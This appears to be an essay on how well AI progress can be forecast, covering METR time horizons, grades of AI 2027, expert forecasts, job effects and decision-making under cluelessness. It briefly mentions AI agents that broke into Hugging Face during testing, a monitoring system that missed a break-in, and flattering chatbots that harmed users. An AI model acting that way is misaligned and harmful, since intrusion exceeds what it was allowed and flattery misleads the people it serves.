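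Extending these trends produced forecasts that could turn out wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded four times out of five on tasks of that length. Over the next fourteen months, doubling every seven months, the six-year average, would have raised the horizon to an hour, and doubling every four months, the recent trend, would have raised it to nearly three. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, reached about four hours, according to a chart reproduced in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Ramez Naam, who spoke of an "event fog" in 1997. The forecast from the six-year average was therefore too low by a factor of four, and the one from the recent trend was much closer.

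METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but recent growth now looked faster. The post *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that companies had gained a lot by spending more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, and that the gains would shrink once this training took up a sizable share of their computing.

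By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models' horizons. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, it fails too few to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the results can't distinguish a horizon of sixteen hours from one of sixty.

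*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tests what happens if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. The horizons could then be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

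William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for the models. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may be due to the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models.

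METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

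### Which scale to read

The research institute Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, which agrees with METR's recent trend.

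The two measures rank models similarly, but Epoch's index has risen linearly while METR's measure has grown exponentially. Computing power has also grown exponentially, so Vinge's half-joking law that software improves with the logarithm of hardware power roughly holds on Epoch's scale but not on METR's.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale can show whether AI progress is speeding up. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has a unit of AI capability that always represents the same improvement. A small rise in a test score might mean that a machine can now make discoveries, or it might mean hardly anything. If Lewis is right, forecasters can predict a score correctly and still not know whether progress is speeding up.

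OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses company data to estimate the 80 percent horizon on real work, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. He puts it at only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated these horizons more than a hundredfold, and that the gap is widening.

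METR's formula can reconcile these numbers. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two ranges, OpenAI's March figures fit a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes with k close to 1, and the October figures fit one of about 2.2 hours with k near 0.66. The 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon divided by 4^(1/k), so it rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, while the 50 percent horizon grows more than two and a half times. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates from two measurements of long tasks to tasks of a few minutes. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks and hardly more reliable on short ones. That progress will be much more noticeable to people who can try three times and keep the best result than to people who want an assistant they needn't check.

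### Scenarios with dates

A trend forecasts a single number, but a scenario also describes what people and companies do. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right. His mistakes included expecting American limits on chip exports in 2024 and the first AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when both came in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't materialize.

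Kokotajlo then led the team behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, but each added detail makes the whole less likely.

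The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had forecast for 2025. At that pace, the takeover of research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the takeover to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Across the fifteen individual predictions, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. Results also varied widely by category. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.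 Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in the team's model but only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got the worst grade. One of the graders explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they now thought AI had helped less at the starting point, in early 2025, than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and that company valuations, which had lagged, were about on track.

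Most of the AI Futures Project's qualitative predictions held. Companies sold agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. Coding agents did more work on their own, and AI helped with programming more than with the rest of research. The project admits that some of its correct predictions were easy, such as its description of how companies already trained their models. It was wrong about the race between companies: it expected the leader to be three to nine months ahead, but later estimated a lead of zero to two months. The project graded its own predictions, but it published a spreadsheet of all the quantitative ones, so others can check those grades.

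### Experts, enthusiasts and boasters

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI's progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for specialists and for *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on other subjects. The specialists gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such scores in July 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the specialists scored about 2.5 bits worse than a 50 percent forecast would have, and the superforecasters about 4.4 bits worse. The institute has since concluded that the median expert on a newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

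A group of enthusiasts did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey on X or in a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Level at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
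|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
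| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 percent while the survey was open. People who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, though they tended to forecast higher test scores.

Individuals who made bold claims in public did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If the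 proof holds, an AI helped solve a Millennium Prize problem less than a year after McLau's deadline, though the model was Anthropic's rather than OpenAI's.

### Jobs, firms and output

Vinge predicted that automation would replace increasingly high-level work as the singularity approached, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. In 1998 he added that the unemployment would have to be persistent, with no new jobs in other sectors to make up for the lost ones. Unemployment in the United States averaged 6.9 percent in 1993, the year of his essay, and a little over 4 percent in 2025. Some more specific forecasts did worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build the image-recognition network, advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training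 places in radiology.

Studies of particular groups do find changes in employment. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the payroll records of millions of Americans to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with those barely exposed. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, even within the same firm. Later versions of the study found a larger gap. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. The comparison within firms rules out the possibility that exposed workers happened to work for companies in trouble, but firms may also have been correcting for overhiring of programmers during the pandemic.

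Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to 2024. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, and any effect on earnings or hours was smaller than 1 percent. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of existing staff. Together they show a possible early sign of Vinge's symptom among young workers, but no sign of general unemployment.

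Firms have adopted AI fairly slowly, and at about the rate they expected. In early 2024, 5.4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and firms' plans implied that 6.6 percent would by the autumn. The actual figure was about 6 percent. A year later it was near 10 percent. It then jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, though much of that jump came from the change in the question.

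AI's effect on output has been the hardest to predict, even for the people doing the work. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did on their own projects. Beforehand, the programmers expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster, and economists and AI experts predicted nearly 40 percent. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had been 20 percent faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones are far better, but it is a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

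Capability seems to have been easier to forecast than its effects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict and useful as slowly as the sceptics predict. The survey gives him some support, since its forecasters expected nearly nine times the rise in public concern that took place. The difference makes sense, because test scores respond to computing power and effort, which grow steadily, but a hospital's decision to replace a radiologist also depends on law, insurance and patients. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who treat a trend in software tasks as a forecast that AI will soon replace office workers.

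The contrast between the capability and revenue forecasts is weaker than it first appears, though. Scores on most tests can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no ceiling. The forecasters predicted only 57 percent of the rise in hacking scores and, measured by growth rates, about two-thirds of the rise in revenue, so they did no worse on revenue than on hacking. They also underestimated revenue, whereas people who expect too much from technology usually overestimate.

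The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecast was 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Compared with forecasting 50 percent on every question, the median forecasts gained 0.26 bits on hacking and 0.38 on autonomy but lost 0.74 on weapons, so they did slightly worse overall. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

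### How far informed people disagree

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that their forecasts hadn't changed much and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Within three months, they had moved their forecast dates by years.

Four METR researchers had meanwhile spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 in October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If five points still mean one doubling, time horizons inside Anthropic now double about every two months.

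METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace without any acceleration is 1, AI would account for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, giving a pace of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts that pace five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This doesn't contradict the 65 percent grade, which covered 2025 and included many other measures.

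The 1.9 estimate warrants caution. According to 凤凰网, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to square with progress only doubling, unless something other than staff time is holding research back or the staff misjudge their own productivity, as the programmers METR studied did.

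Few forecasters had expected the pace of AI R&D even to double. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his team, had put the chance of such acceleration at about 4 percent. Mowshowitz thinks they should have expected it, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

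Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. His team defines this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human team in the world and no AI researchers. His whole team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance a little below half. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but notes that most people who worry about such disasters still expect them to be years away.

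If one report can move a forecast by three years, the forecast can't have contained much information about the year. Such a shift is roughly what one would see if the forecast horizon were shrinking, as it should near Vinge's wall, but also if change had merely sped up or if forecasters had lacked facts that a company was keeping private. The last explanation probably accounts for a large part of the shift, since Anthropic's staff could watch the new models improve while outsiders had to wait for METR.

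Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions ought to have similar answers, but the wording moved the date by 69 years. Forecasts can also change a lot in a year. In 2022 the answer to the first question was 2060.

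Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a "weakly general" AI will arrive, which has to pass a few written tests and a video game test, and when a stronger kind will arrive that must also be able to assemble a model car. They have usually expected the stronger kind several years later. Lifland's team distinguishes the superhuman researcher from an AI that could automate all white-collar work, and its members put the chance of the latter arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Two people whose forecasts differ by years may therefore just be predicting different kinds of AI.

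Definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Naam, like Lifland and colleagues, is talking about AI that does AI research. They disagree about whether test scores show how close it is. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, similarly disagrees with Lifland: he accepts that scores will rise quickly, but doubts that they measure progress towards replacing people, which he expects to take decades. The models' failure to design a useful test for METR favours Erdil and Naam, since choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. The trend at OpenAI gives Lifland some support. In March 2026, its agents failed on more than three-quarters of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. In October they failed on fewer, though still more than half.

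## What does the answer change for decisions made now?

Lifland and Erdil differ by decades about when machines will replace people, but companies and governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows who is right. Bostrom pointed out in his 1998 comment that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it. There would then be no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

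This objection applies only to reasons that depend on what happens beyond the wall. Someone who believed in the wall could still want to stop an AI company's agents from breaking into other people's computers this year, or to help people who lose their jobs before superintelligence arrives. They could also try to prevent superintelligence altogether, but they would need some reason to think that what lies beyond the wall is worse than what we have now.

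Hanson and Sandberg were more worried about how the idea affected people's thinking. Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people who cared about the future. Sandberg compared the idea to ending an inquiry by appealing to the will of God. He added that many people who see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable come to feel helpless. Broderick warned that anyone who put off the analysis because it seemed frightening or silly would lose the chance to influence the outcome.

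Vinge replied to Hanson that thinking ahead is "a matter of life and death" in a slow transition. This makes sense because people would then make decisions for decades while superhuman minds already existed. But thinking ahead could matter even more in a fast transition, because there would be no time to do it later. It would be useless only if nothing people decided beforehand could affect the result.

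### How much foresight a decision needs

Suppose there are two possible futures, and a government has to choose between two policies. Policy A is worth +100 in the first future and −100 in the second. Policy B is worth −100 in the first and +100 in the second. If p is the probability of the first future, the expected values are

A: 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

B: 100 − 200p.

At p = 0.5, both policies are worth zero, and the government has no reason to prefer either. At p = 0.6, A is worth +20 and B is worth −20. Moving the forecast from 50 to 60 percent removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty, but it makes A clearly better than B.

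This works only if the estimate is reliable. Suppose the future a forecaster considers more likely comes about a fraction r of the time. Acting on the forecasts is worth 200r − 100 on average, however confident the forecaster feels. Someone who says "60 percent" gains an average of 20 if they are right 60 percent of the time, gains nothing if they are right half the time, and loses 10 if they are right 45 percent of the time. Nobody can measure r for forecasts about the world after superintelligence, and even the record of forecasts about the world before it is mixed.

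### When nobody can settle on the odds

In some cases people can't agree on even a rough value for p. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences, only one of which she considers a serious problem.

If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't cancel out. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, they will typically add up to about a thousand units in one direction or the other, far more than the one unit of good you did by helping the old lady. The typical size of the total grows with the square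 root of the number of effects.

Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that *not* helping her would. The two possibilities should therefore get equal probability, so they cancel exactly in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't. You can then decide based on the effects you can foresee.

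*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have much better long-run effects than another, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments for and against the view that a larger population is good. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Many choices about AI look similar. If a company lets anyone download a powerful model, defenders get better tools and power is less concentrated, but the company can never take the model back.

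Greaves considers representing this state of mind by a set of probabilities. In the two-policy example, suppose the evidence allows any p from 0.4 to 0.7. Policy A is then worth between −20 and +40, and B between −40 and +20. A liberal rule permits a policy unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits both. A restrictive rule permits a policy only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both. Greaves thinks a rule that leaves it indeterminate whether each policy is permitted best fits the discomfort of such choices, but like the other two rules, it gives the government no way to choose between A and B.

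Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) applies the liberal rule to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. He argues that many of their rankings of causes are in tension with the rule, because the indirect effects of their actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases is untenable, so the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

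Greaves isn't sure how deep the problem goes. People deciding whether to have children, and governments deciding whether to go to war, also face conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people would regard permanent paralysis over such decisions as a kind of illness. The government can choose without a precise forecast if the whole range of its estimate lies on one side of 50 percent. If the evidence allowed any p from 0.55 to 0.7, for example, policy A would be better throughout, by at least 20.

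### Methods for partial foresight

When the range includes 50 percent, it may help to look for another policy. Suppose policy C is worth +10 in both futures.

| Policy | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 0 | +20 | +40 |
| B | +20 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| C | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

C is best whenever p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, which is when forecasts are least informative. If p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the liberal rule permits all three policies. Someone who chooses C is then adding a preference for avoiding losses, which seems reasonable but doesn't follow from the probabilities. In practice, it is hard to find a policy that does tolerably well in every future, including those nobody has thought of.

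Vinge preferred to work with scenarios. He thought that comparing plausible ones could show people which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest, though he didn't claim to know what would happen. In one of the posts from Finney and colleagues, he divided the possibilities "for planning purposes" into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity or none that anyone would recognize. For the last, he imagined someone in 2050 who had to write an essay on why it had been obvious all along that nothing would happen. The essay would describe a long series of failed software projects, with the Y2K bug as the first famous example.

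Vinge saw that failed projects would be a poor symptom, because some would happen even if the singularity were on its way. A symptom is informative only if it is much more likely in one scenario than the other. If a forecaster starts with equal odds, and big software failures have a 90 percent chance if there will be no singularity and an 80 percent chance if there will be one, seeing them raises the probability of no singularity only from 50 to 53 percent. A symptom with chances of 60 and 10 percent would raise it to 86 percent. This is why Vinge paid more attention to how programmers built large systems. He also suggested watching whether the best research organizations stopped running short of scientists and engineers, which would be a sign that machines were doing their work.

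Porter proposed a more systematic method in 1998. A forecaster collects every scenario, including those without a singularity, and looks for the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question, which forms one axis of a matrix. Each cell is one possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of scenario that nobody has worked out yet. The forecaster can use the matrix to find some of the scenarios missing from a list, but not questions that nobody has asked. The matrix also gets large quickly, since ten questions with three possible answers each give 59,049 cells. Vinge liked the idea that almost every cell would have a story in it, but noted that planners often do well to concentrate on three or four scenarios and a few wildcards.

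A forecast can also be useful if it is conditional. Bostrom's track hypothesis, for example, says what to expect if the makers of a superintelligence succeed in giving it their values. In 1998 Sandberg discussed another condition, whether new technology spreads faster than it advances. Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one, but a sizeable share of the population soon did. If the leaders in some technology double their abilities every year and everyone else copies them two years later, the leaders will always be four times ahead. If they double every three months, with the same delay in copying, they will be 256 times ahead. A government that doesn't know which will happen can still know that delays in spreading the technology will matter far more if progress is fast.

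### Preparing for challenges that people can name

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) assumes that people can identify many of the coming problems, if not their solutions. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. To show why this would be difficult, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start work now on issues such as the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and safeguards against a small group using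 AI to seize power.

One objection is that if superintelligence is aligned with human wishes, people can ask it to solve these problems, and if it isn't, they won't be able to solve anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But a group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years.

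Some bargains are possible only before the outcome is known. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power to a one-in-five chance of having all of it. They could then agree to share, as long as neither knew who would win. Ignorance is useful in this case, because the winner would have no reason to share once the outcome had been decided or reliably forecast.

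The objection that the list of challenges may be wrong is harder to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which may be most of them. They add that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the coming century's ideas and problems would have missed many of the major ones entirely. Rules written for the wrong problem can also stay in force for a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

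Their best reply is that much of what they recommend isn't tied to any one challenge. They want civil servants to be able to use the best AI models, and they want better tools for checking arguments and making forecasts. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may seem too modest to justify a response. People would also have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work, which is hard when impressions of productivity and measured progress differ as widely as they did at Anthropic.

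### Resilience when forecasts can't be trusted

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor trust forecasts much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no proper basis. Insurers can count past car accidents, and poker players have an exact model of the deck, but people who estimate AI risk have neither, and their numbers often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether any given policy, including doing nothing, would help or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the kind of calculation that favoured policy A at 60 percent. They look for policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are mistaken.

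They call this approach *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They also want policymakers to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right. A forecast that an asteroid has a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth reflects a lack of measurements, and better ones can show whether it will. They think catastrophic misalignment is similar, because research may show whether the assumptions behind it are true.

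In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they don't mean predictable. They point out that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while many widely predicted dangers, such as election manipulation, hadn't materialized. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but decline to say what would come after it. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. This limit is much like Vinge's wall, except that it doesn't depend on superhuman minds.

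The most serious objection is that resilience also relies on a forecast, that society will have the ability and time to recover from shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They expect a system that misinterprets commands to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a system can evidently harm outsiders before anyone decides to trust it.

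Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that early warning and incident reporting are what was missing before that attack. That seems right, but they also favour open releases of models and competition among regulators, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a fast transition might not leave time for that.

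People can agree on some policies without settling this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, report that the two camps disagree fundamentally about the long run but largely share near-term priorities.

### Slowing down to see more

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. In the same month, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers wrote in a paper that some tentative extrapolations showed AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The case for slowing down depends on people being able to foresee more as an event approaches, provided it approaches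 slowly enough for them to use what they learn.

The two-policy example shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a government's forecasts are right 60 percent of the time, so acting on them now is worth 20. If waiting a year reduces the payoff by 15 in either future, waiting is better only if the forecasts will then be right more than 67.5 percent of the time. A delay gives people more time to train officials, negotiate treaties and study existing models. But people can learn some things only by watching more capable machines, and slowing the development of those machines slows that learning equally. Amodei's evaluators could be useful at any pace of development, because they would let outsiders see what a company's staff already know.

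But if only the cautious slow down, less careful people may take the lead. Vinge thought in 1998 that a hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two countries spying on each other, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for good, and both taking enormous risks in the final hours. The coordination Amodei calls for is one answer to this danger, if it works. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce a related policy, limiting who can build powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and enforcement would require unprecedented international cooperation.

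### Does ignorance favour caution?

The case for caution depends on knowing something about the possible outcomes. A driver who brakes in fog knows that a crash could kill them, that arriving late probably won't, and that the brakes work. In the two-policy example, suppose policy A would lose 1,000 in the bad future instead of 100. Even with a 60 percent chance of the good future, policy A's expected value is now 60 − 400 = −340. Caution is right here because the possible loss is known to be much larger than the possible gain. A believer in strong unpredictability can't claim to know that about superintelligence.

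Another argument starts from the fact that people can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and almost all the ways a superintelligence could arrange matter fall outside it. On this argument, if we know nothing about which arrangement it would choose, we should expect one in which people can't live. But knowing nothing about the choice doesn't determine which possibilities should get equal odds. Greaves illustrates this problem with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The probability that its cover is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours. Similarly, people have an even chance of surviving if the possibilities are "people survive" and "people don't survive", but almost no chance if we count arrangements of matter. Anyone who prefers to count arrangements needs a reason, such as the argument that a superintelligence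 would be indifferent to us, which is itself a prediction.

The best case for caution is that waiting keeps more options open, because people can usually end a delay but may not be able to undo a superintelligence. Opponents of delay reply that it also has consequences that are hard to foresee, some of them permanent. People may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a more reckless government may take the lead. The novelist David Brin argued in 1998 that nuclear and biological weapons were spreading so fast that humanity needed to grow rapidly in sanity and wisdom to survive. He thought a singularity highly likely and the alternative "too awful to accept". If he was right about the weapons, delay is dangerous too.

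A long delay therefore fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness fairly well, since there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Judging a thirty-year worldwide halt, for example, would require forecasts about governments, weapons and medical research that nobody knows how to make. A short delay may not fit the description. If a company waits three months to repair a monitoring system that has already missed a break-in, it can estimate the lost revenue and test whether the repair works.
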